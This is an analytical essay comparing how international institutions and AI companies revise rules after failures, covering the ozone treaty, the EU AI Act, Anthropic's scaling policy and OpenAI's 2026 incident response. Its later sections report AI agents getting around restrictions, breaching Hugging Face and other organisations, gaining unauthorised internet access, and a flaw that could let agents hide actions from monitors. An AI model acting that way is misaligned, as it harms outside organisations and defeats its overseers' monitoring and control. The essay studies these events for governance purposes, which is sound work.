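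CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists could see the rise without relying on China's figures. They could locate much of it because there happened to be monitoring stations downwind, which the parties had not arranged for this purpose. Large parts of the world, especially in the global South, have no such stations nearby. Stopping the violation once it was known took much less time than closing this gap in monitoring. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties still could not agree at their November 2026 meeting on how to set up more stations, or on new measures against illegal trade.

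A similar gap exists for HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in some chemical plants. Observed levels in the atmosphere do not match the emissions that countries report. The parties responded in November 2026 by asking for more analysis and encouraging governments to share their data voluntarily.

### What the treaty has achieved

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around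 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The core report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was one of the least severe in more than two decades, according to WMO (2026). The next one was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually powerful ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their levels in the year 2000. In Koremenos's terms, weather is noise, and the parties need many years of measurements to separate it from the effect of their rules.

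The parties also made at least one mistake that went uncorrected for decades. They exempted CFCs and related chemicals that factories use up as raw material (feedstock), assuming that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann et al. (2026) put typical emissions at 3.6 per cent of production. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If leakage continues at this rate, ozone outside the tropics and polar regions could take about seven years longer to recover. The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would probably require an amendment, though governments could tighten domestic controls on leaks.

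### The theory

The legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel set out the theory behind experimentalist governance in a 1998 article, *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*. They took their model from manufacturers that could not fully specify a product in advance. These firms set provisional targets, let teams and suppliers try different designs, compared the results and traced faults to their causes. Dorf and Sabel thought public bodies could work the same way. Local authorities would choose their own methods, provided they shared their results, and central authorities would compare those results to raise standards for everyone.

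Sabel and Zeitlin reduced experimentalist governance to four steps: setting provisional goals, trying different methods, comparing results and revising. Central and local bodies together set the goals and ways of measuring progress. Local bodies may choose their own methods, but in return they must report their results and justify those methods to peers who have tried something else.

In *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014), Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Sabel argued that states can use this method with one another on problems too uncertain for them to write complete rules and monitor compliance. The governments must still agree on basic principles, and they need the cooperation of people outside government who know how things work in practice. Their examples were the Montreal Protocol, the disability rights convention and an agreement to protect dolphins from tuna fishing.

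The theory also needs to explain why anyone would reveal useful information to competitors. A company that has found a cheap substitute might keep it secret, and one that has not looked for a substitute might claim that none exists. The usual answer is a penalty default, an outcome so unattractive to all parties that its threat makes them cooperate and share what they know. The term comes from contract law, where Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used it in 1989 for a rule that courts apply when a contract has a gap, and that is unwelcome enough to make the parties state what they want in advance.

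### Cleaning circuit boards without CFCs

In *Fixing the Climate*, Sabel and David Victor, who studies climate policy, treat the Montreal Protocol as one of the great successes of this approach. The electronics industry is a good example of the four steps. Soldering leaves a sticky residue called flux on circuit boards, and in the 1980s manufacturers washed it off with a solvent called CFC-113. Many engineers doubted that they could replace the solvent without making the boards less reliable.

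The 1987 treaty set the provisional goal of cutting total production and consumption of the original CFCs, with each weighted by how much ozone it destroys. It did not specify which industries had to cut first or what they should use instead.

Engineers at the companies that made or used CFCs then experimented with alternatives. PlenaMata, a website about the Amazon that presents the treaty as a model, describes these production and chemical engineers as the treaty's front-line problem-solvers. In January 1988, AT&T announced that a solvent derived from citrus fruit and similar sources could clean many of its circuit boards. Other firms tried washing with water, or changed the flux so that it left almost no residue and the boards needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian equipment maker, had stopped using CFC-113 by early 1992.

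For the third step, the treaty's technology panel set up Technical Options Committees for solvents, refrigeration, aerosols and other uses. According to PlenaMata, their members included private-sector experts, regulators and independent researchers, who examined each other's results. A manufacturer that said no substitute worked had to convince people who might have solved the same problem in their own factories. Peer review also revealed that American military specifications effectively required CFC-113 for cleaning many circuit boards. Officials and companies jointly devised tests of whether alternatives cleaned as well, and the armed forces changed their requirements.

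The committees reported their findings to the parties, who used them to revise the limits in 1990 and 1992. Each success made a faster phase-out look more realistic, and tighter deadlines gave the remaining users a stronger reason to experiment.

For an electronics company, the penalty default was to lose CFC-113 with nothing to replace it. The company could ask its government to seek an exemption, but the parties would grant one only if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and no feasible alternative existed. The same committees advised on these requests, so companies could not easily bluff. Companies also risked losing customers to competitors that had already switched. Foreword Reviews summarises the penalty default in *Fixing the Climate* as lost markets and more regulation for those that lagged behind.

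Governments also faced a penalty for staying out of the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that refused to join could still make its own CFCs, but it would find it harder to buy or sell them abroad.

The penalty was worse for some than for others. Chemical companies with substitutes to sell could profit from an early ban, but a small refrigerator maker in a poor country could not. The Multilateral Fund compensated the users who had the most to lose, so the Montreal Protocol relied on payments as well as threats.

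### Was ozone an easy problem?

In *We need political not technological innovation*, Battistoni shares Sabel and Victor's frustration with global climate diplomacy but worries that their main example is the Montreal Protocol. She asks why its lessons have not helped climate policy over the past three decades.

Critics of the comparison usually give three reasons. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Those companies could develop substitutes and keep selling chemicals, whereas a coal company can't easily become a solar company. The damage developed over decades, which gave scientists time to measure it and governments time to change the limits twice.

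Experimentalists reply that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. In 1987 many uses had no proven substitute, and companies warned of great disruption. Substitutes exist partly because of the technical committees' work. This reply is persuasive for electronics, where companies found several solutions that no central planner had specified. It is weaker for refrigeration, where DuPont and other producers had studied possible replacements in the 1970s but stopped because customers would not pay for them. In that case the treaty mainly created a market for substitutes that chemists already had good reason to think they could make.

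The reply does not answer the other two objections. Having few producers made a ban easier to enforce, however much engineers still had to learn. And the experimentalist cycle had enough time to run because industry happened to build its products on chlorine compounds. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead, he thought, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole all over the world in the 1970s, before scientists understood the chemistry.

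Climate diplomacy has lacked these advantages. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrial countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Governments agreed on a second round of targets in 2012, but the amendment needed ratification and came into force only on 31 December 2020, the day those targets expired. The Paris Agreement of 2015 looks more experimentalist. Each country writes its own pledge, reports on it and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. But the agreement does not penalise countries that pledge little, and the United States has left it. Full implementation of the latest pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with the 45 per cent needed for the UN's lowest pathway back to 1.5°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31*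 (2026) reports that the annual climate conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a new pact. A draft from that conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), still claimed that the Paris Agreement was working, since some projections before 2015 had pointed to more than 4°C of warming and full implementation of current plans would mean about 2.6°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of that improvement, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from the treaty's.

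Sabel and Victor see the Paris Agreement as at best an umbrella for local experiments. They would start with particular industries and groups willing to try new technology, and spread what works. Annicchiarico, Baratta and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing the Climate with Experimentalist Governance?*, a discussion in which Sabel took part, agree that the Montreal Protocol succeeded and ask how governments could apply its model to climate change. The penalty default would be the hardest part to apply. Governments could threaten to cut off CFCs because their economies could manage without them, but cutting off fossil fuels before substitutes are ready would do so much damage that few companies would believe the threat.

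These comparisons don't isolate the effect of experimentalist procedures. The Montreal Protocol also had few producers to regulate, slow damage, generous funding and trade restrictions, most of which Kyoto lacked. The strongest evidence for the procedures comes from within the ozone case, where the parties tightened existing limits by adjustment in months but needed years to bring in amendments.

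### What a fast AI transition would need

Governments and companies would first need a shared sense of the problem. In 1985 governments disagreed about CFC limits, but they all wanted to keep the ozone layer. They also had a common measure, because chemists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of each chemical would destroy. With AI, some governments may worry most about losing control of a system, while others fear that a rival will control a better one. They could begin an experimentalist process without identical fears, but they would need an outcome they all wanted to avoid and a way to tell whether it was becoming more likely. The amount of computing power used to train a model is easy to count but only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is.

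People with no interest in hiding the results would have to be able to observe them. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 in air that everyone shares, but a company can train and use a dangerous AI system inside its own data centre without releasing anything that outsiders can sample. Outsiders may be able to count chips and estimate electricity use, but they would need tests, access or honest reports to learn what the system can do. They would also need to detect problems much faster. Six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its discovery, and some AI developers expect the whole transition to take less time than that.

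Early failures would have to be tolerable. An engineer whose CFC substitute left residue on a circuit board could throw the board away, and the parties could tighten a weak CFC limit three years later. The ozone layer will take decades to heal, but they could still try again. Many AI failures are also tolerable, such as a fault in a product that a company is testing under official supervision in a regulatory sandbox. Experiments would be much harder to justify if one failure could cause irreversible harm, because the method depends on being able to compare several results and change course.

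Even if failures are tolerable, the Montreal timetable could be too slow. An ordinary adjustment takes just over a year from proposal to entry into force, so the parties could complete at most one in two years. An AI agreement could let an expert body make small changes within weeks, but governments would have to trust it with decisions that might cost their companies a great deal.

The penalty default would have to be credible, especially to those in the lead. The threat of losing access to advanced chips or large markets might give smaller companies and countries a reason to join and share information, but it would matter less to a country that makes the chips or a company whose customers have no good alternative. In the 1980s the United States was a leading producer of CFCs, yet it pushed for strict international limits, partly because its companies expected regulation at home and did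 not want foreign competitors to escape it. A government that expects to win a race in AI may prefer no agreement, in which case failing to reach one would not penalize it.

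## How AI rules were revised in 2025 and 2026

The parties to the Montreal Protocol need just over a year to tighten a limit. In 2026 the European Union amended its AI law eight months after the first proposal, and OpenAI rewrote some of its internal safety rules within weeks of a serious incident. These speeds are less encouraging for a fast AI transition than they look, because the EU's biggest change postponed rules that no company had yet had to follow, and OpenAI needed nobody else's consent. OpenAI's rival Anthropic also withdrew its best-known safety promise that year, although no accident had shown that the promise was a mistake.

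### Provisions for learning in the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the next three years. It bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It treats others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and requires the makers of such systems to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules.

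The European Commission can update parts of the Act by itself, unless Parliament or the member governments object. For example, it can add high-risk uses to the list or change the amount of computing power above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk. New bans require an amendment that Parliament and the governments both pass. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses or the list of bans needs changing, and it must report on the whole Act by August 2029. The division between updates and amendments resembles the one between adjustments and amendments in the Montreal Protocol, except that an EU amendment binds every member state without ratification.

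A code of practice fills in the details for general-purpose models, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners commented on them. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began. Critics had several chances to object during the drafting, but only to the rules' predicted effects, because nobody had tried the rules yet.

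Evidence from companies then has to reach the people who can change the law. In *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe this route with a diagram borrowed from the sociologist James Coleman. The law pushes developers to change and test their systems. One developer's results rarely justify changing the law, so national authorities and the Commission's AI Office have to combine results from many developers and pass them up to the Commission. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues find that the Act lacks a clear technical basis for doing this. For example, if two companies test for bias in different ways, a regulator can't easily combine their results.

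### What sandboxes are meant to teach regulators

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator launched the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since copied the model, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. The AI Act was the first EU law to require member states to set up sandboxes, originally by August 2026.

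Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applicants. The company doesn't know exactly what the regulator will accept as proof of fairness, and the regulator doesn't know how well such software works. They agree on a plan and test the software together, and the regulator explains what the law requires. If the company follows the plan in good faith, the regulator will not fine it for breaking the Act, though the company still has to pay for any damage it causes. At the end the regulator writes a report on what it has learned, which might be that a common fairness test misses some kinds of discrimination, or that a legal requirement is impossible to check.

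In *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, the legal scholar Ruschemeier (2025) introduces a collection of studies on how sandboxes work in practice. One contributor, Deirdre Ahern, found that Spain already had an AI sandbox, but that most member states had not announced plans for one. She expects supervision to take up a great deal of regulators' time. Companies may also be reluctant to take part, because although regulators must take a sandbox report into account, it does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues add that some companies fear penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices.

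Older sandboxes have produced little evidence about learning, partly because few people looked for it. Armando Guio Español and Pascal Koenig report in the same collection that earlier studies mostly judged sandboxes by whether they promoted innovation and helped products reach the market. A study of the Brazilian central bank's sandbox found it complex and expensive to run, and warned that regulators that leave most of the initiative to companies may lose some of their competence.

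The AI Act also allows companies to test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox. Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes argue that regulators learn little from these tests, and that companies treat them as a last step before selling the product.

Sandboxes may still be able to teach regulators, despite these findings, since most of the European ones had barely started. But regulators are unlikely to learn much from them about the most powerful models. Ruschemeier would bar major technology companies from sandboxes so that smaller companies benefit. That may be good for competition, but regulators would then learn about recruitment software rather than the systems that could cause the worst failures.

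### The 2026 Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the Act as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules. The new law, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the high-risk duties were due to start six days later. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes this timing as the very last minute.

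The Omnibus moved the start date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. AI built into products such as medical devices got a 12-month extension. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with final dates by which they would start regardless. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around those more easily, but the duties could again take effect before the standards exist.

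In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers report that the bodies that write technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to check compliance, so companies faced heavier costs than expected. This is evidence that the timetable was wrong. But the high-risk duties had never applied, so there was no experience of whether they prevented harm or cost too much once standards were available. By Haas's test the postponement was adaptation, because it did not require anyone to rethink what makes an AI system dangerous.

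Political and business pressure also played a part. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser mention reports that the Trump administration had pressed the EU to loosen its rules, especially for large American companies. European companies had also asked for a delay. The missing standards gave the Commission a good reason to do what the administration and companies already wanted, so the timing alone can't show whether the missing standards or the pressure mattered more.

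The Omnibus also added two bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal, but Parliament and the governments added them during the negotiations because the tools had come into widespread use. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. This is a better example of learning from harm, and it took only months. A company whose general image generator could produce such images must take reasonable measures to prevent this. Lawmakers tied those measures to the state of the art, so the standard can rise without another amendment.

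The new law has mixed effects. Its bans close a gap. The postponement spares companies from duties they could not yet have been confident of meeting, but it leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months. Even so, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) finds that the new law rolled back nothing already in force. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office run a sandbox at EU level, which could help with the shortage of national ones. It allows testing outside sandboxes for more products, although Genicot and Moraes had found that regulators learn little from such tests.

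Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser defend revision in principle, arguing that governments have more than "one shot" at regulating AI because people can change rules once they understand the problem better. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. Their argument works well for the high-risk duties, since the EU can still introduce them in 2027. But changing a rule doesn't undo harm that happened under the old one. They also concede that rules usually persist even when new evidence suggests a change, because agreement is hard to reach.

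### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set protections for each. If its models became too capable for its existing protections, Anthropic would pause training until the protections were adequate. The company had in effect set itself a penalty default, since it would fall behind competitors if it neglected safety work.

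| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels; promise to pause if protections fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Clearer thresholds for dangerous capabilities; longest gap between full tests raised from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More detailed thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers some threats from insiders |
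| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; published safety roadmaps and risk reports |

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The less careful companies would then set the pace. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

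The 2024 version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones, and OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy in April 2025. Thresholds had also proved harder to apply than the first version assumed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, tests had not shown that the model needed stricter protections, but the company applied them because it could not rule out the need.

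Critics saw the change as Anthropic weakening its commitments under competitive pressure. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would set a company back, and Anthropic gave up its promise as its models were becoming more capable and the race was getting closer. The new policy keeps the option of pausing for when Anthropic has a large lead, which is when waiting would set it back least. Critics can also point to version 2.2 of the policy, which relaxed the security standard days before Anthropic first had to meet it.

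Anthropic's argument is still serious. If rivals will not stop, a single company's pause may add little safety, and the company loses influence over how others behave. The change may even count as learning, since Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would follow its example, and by 2026 it had reason to think that they would not follow far enough. But this was also the conclusion that best suited its business. No failed safeguard or dangerous pause prompted the change, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was acting on what it had learned or on its commercial interest.

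A company can revise its own policy whenever its management and board agree. This let Anthropic publish four revisions in less than two and a half years, far faster than any treaty in the earlier cases was revised. But the same freedom makes it easy to weaken a commitment just before it starts to matter, whereas no government can relax a Montreal Protocol limit by itself.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the second pause

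In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The table gives the main dates in the aftermath, most of them from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its other statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
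| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents getting around restrictions |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident over related problems, and resumes testing after repairs |
| 11–13 July | The agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
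| 7 August | OpenAI says that Astra, a coming model, may reach its Critical level for cyberattacks, and extends monitoring of it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish a separate one |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
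| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pauses and security changes |
| 20 September | A second incident leads OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes that training |
| 22–23 October | METR and Redwood report further weaknesses; OpenAI announces the restart |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four outside organisations that will assess its safety work |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its revised safeguards |

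OpenAI's slowest step was recognising the problem. About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the discovery that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The people handling the 5 July security incident did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. After OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it disclosed its involvement within a day (OpenAI, 2026), announced new rules after 29 days and restarted the large run after 39 days.

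The first pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped some other work that let models run code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

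OpenAI extended its monitoring rules in several steps. Before July it had monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. By 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra the requirement covered every use of tools. By November the requirement had spread to all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

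OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required by the new rules used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

### Whether OpenAI's new rules were better

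OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring already knowing what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also says that the safeguards the company already used for customers would probably have prevented the breach. Much of the correction was therefore to apply known measures to internal tests. This helps explain why OpenAI could act so quickly, and it makes the case a weak guide to how long a company would need to fix a problem with no known remedy.

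OpenAI had treated isolation from the internet as the main protection during internal tests. EconoTimes reports that the company later concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. This is learning by Haas's test, because OpenAI changed its view of what keeps internal testing safe.

The second incident came 23 days after the large run restarted. A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The August rules had not prevented the incident, but OpenAI said it had contained it. This time the company barred internet access during training and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the second suspension at 11 days. OpenAI made this correction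 faster than the one in the summer, but needed it because the earlier quick repair had left a fault.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the signs that staff had missed in May and June. In October the two organisations described other vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its product safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

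The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

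So a company can pause without having promised to, which somewhat weakens the critics' case against Anthropic's new policy. But both companies decided for themselves which work to stop and when it was safe to resume.

### Agreeing on rules with rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic had each learned something about testing dangerous models, but in August neither was bound by the other's rules. That began to change in September, when the head of Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let in outside evaluators. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent assessments of safety controls. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

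OpenAI presented its assessment programme in November partly as meeting that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each examine a different part of its safety work, with access to some unreleased models, training data and source code. California sued the company the same week. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

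Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers told NPR that the programme fell well short of this (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

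These limits matter because the summer's most important failure was in internal communication. Staff in one team had seen the problem in May, but nobody passed the warning on. An assessor who could read internal messages and talk freely to employees would have had a better chance of noticing this.

On 29 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Before crossing each agreed threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and the first requirement would be that people can monitor what the system does. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* explains that the aim is to avoid putting cautious companies at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic had cited this disadvantage in February when it dropped its promise. A shared rule could remove it, but only if the companies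 believed their rivals were complying.

The proposal leaves open who would verify a company's claim that it can spot risky behaviour (*OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The thresholds would also be difficult to measure. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it considers the closest thing to an IQ score for models. But it acknowledges that such scores don't show whether people can control a model. The companies would also have to agree on how to compare models trained on different data. OpenAI had changed its own rules within a month of the breach, but at the end of November, four months after the breach, the shared rules were still one company's proposal.

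### The channel between the United States and China

Governments responded more slowly and agreed on less. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange is due by November. The announcement came 66 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The two governments had been discussing AI since 2024, so the breach was probably not the only reason for the announcement.

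Such a channel could help the two governments notice failures sooner. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. They could also warn each other about a weakness that affects both. But the agreement does not require either government to change how its companies train or test models. Each side also has a reason to keep quiet about its worst incidents, because reporting them might reveal what its systems can do or where its defences are weak. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement of 26 September called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

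Washington and Moscow took a similar first step after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when they agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct communications link. The link limited no weapons, but in August the two governments and Britain signed the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and the crisis gave them a reason to finish the agreement. The United States and China had no comparable draft agreement on AI in September 2026.

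## What the cases share and how long each revision took

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but governments have usually taken much longer to revise a whole set of rules. The table shows how long one revision took in each of five fields, from the start of the failure until the new rule took effect.

| Field | First attempt | Failure | How people noticed | Revised rule | Time taken | Cost of the failure |
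|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | League Covenant, 1920 | Members would not risk war to stop Japan or Italy | Open invasions | UN Charter, 1945 | 14 years | The League did not prevent a war that killed tens of millions |
| Trade disputes | GATT's dispute procedure, 1947 | Weak rulings, which the losing side could block | Complaints from governments | Binding WTO rulings, 1995 | 15 years | Unresolved disputes and some lost trade |
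| Nuclear inspections | Comprehensive safeguards, 1971 | Iraq hid an enrichment programme | Inspections after Iraq lost a war | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 16 years | Iraq worked towards a bomb for a decade but did not build one |
| Ozone | 50 per cent cut in CFCs, 1987 | The cut was too small | Measurements of the atmosphere | Complete phase-out, binding from 1991 | 3½ years | Extra ozone loss, which takes decades to heal |
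| AI testing | OpenAI's reliance on isolating its tests from the internet | Agents broke into Hugging Face | A security alert | Monitoring of all internal work with tools, 2026 | 6 months | A breach with little economic damage |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The nuclear figure starts around 1981, when Iraq began its secret work. The revision took only six years if counted from the discovery of that work in 1991.

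The speed of revision seems to have depended more on whose consent was needed than on how much damage the failure did, and the most ruinous failure did not lead to the fastest revision. OpenAI could change its rules alone, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol could outvote a government that held out, while the founders of the UN and the WTO had to negotiate new treaties. Five hand-picked cases can't establish this explanation, though the protocol's quick adjustments and slow amendments are consistent with it.

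The revisions also differ in how much they replaced and whom they bind. Governments dissolved the League but kept its court and much of its technical work. The other four revisions built more directly on rules already working. WTO rulings and Montreal limits bind every member, while the Additional Protocol binds only states that accept it. OpenAI can rewrite its own rules again.

Each revised rule had a serious weakness of its own, such as the UN veto or the gap that led to OpenAI's second incident. Time for one revision may therefore not be enough.

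### Do lasting institutions come from failure?

Each case is in the table because somebody revised a rule, so these cases cannot test the premise that durable institutions mostly came from failure and revision. Studying only institutions that survived leads to survivorship bias, in which a feature looks like the cause of success even though institutions that failed may have had it too.

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni collected data that reduce this problem. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) lists 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 of which (39 per cent) no longer existed in 2015. She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved it, replaced it,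 merged it with another or let its treaty expire, or if it had been inactive for more than ten years.

An organisation's risk of dying fell once it had survived its first few decades. The average age at death was 23, and 22 per cent of the organisations that died did so within ten years of their founding. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015.

Her figures also allow a rough test of the premise. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organisations, and 343 organisations were alive in 2015. Even if each of the 61 had one successor and all of those successors survived, they would make up only about 18 per cent of the living organisations. Adding the 40 that merged with or joined another organisation would raise this to 29 per cent. Most surviving organisations therefore did not formally take over from a dead one.

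This is evidence against the premise if the premise means that failed organisations had to close and be replaced by better ones. It is weaker evidence about repairs within an existing organisation, such as the new inspection rules after Iraq, because the data do not record them. The data also leave out organisations that never opened, like the International Trade Organization, and cases where founders applied a lesson from an unrelated organisation.

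An organisation's death also does not mean that its design was faulty or that anybody learned from it. In a later article, *What Kills International Organisations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death. The commission that ran navigation on the lower Danube had its own ships, police and courts, and survived the First World War. It ended in 1939 because growing Russian power in eastern Europe undermined Western control of the river.

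### Why security bodies are harder to replace

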